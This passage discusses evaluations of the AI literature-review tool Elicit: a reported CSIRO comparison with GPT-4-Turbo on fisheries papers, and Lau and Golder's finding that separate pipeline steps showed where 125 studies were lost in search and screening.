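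According to the company that makes Elicit, a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared the tool with one call to GPT-4-Turbo and with several calls, on data from papers about managing fisheries, and Elicit gave the best answers. This comes somewhat closer to testing the effect of Elicit's steps, but Elicit also differed from both alternatives in other ways. The company doesn't explain whether the several calls divided the task or repeated it.

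Separate steps did make Elicit's failures easier to locate. Lau and Golder could count 91 studies lost in the search and 34 in screening, so a developer would know to work on the search first. A finished report with no record of the papers considered would have shown only that 125 studies were missing. Lau and Golder could identify where the studies were lost because other people had already completed the four reviews by hand.
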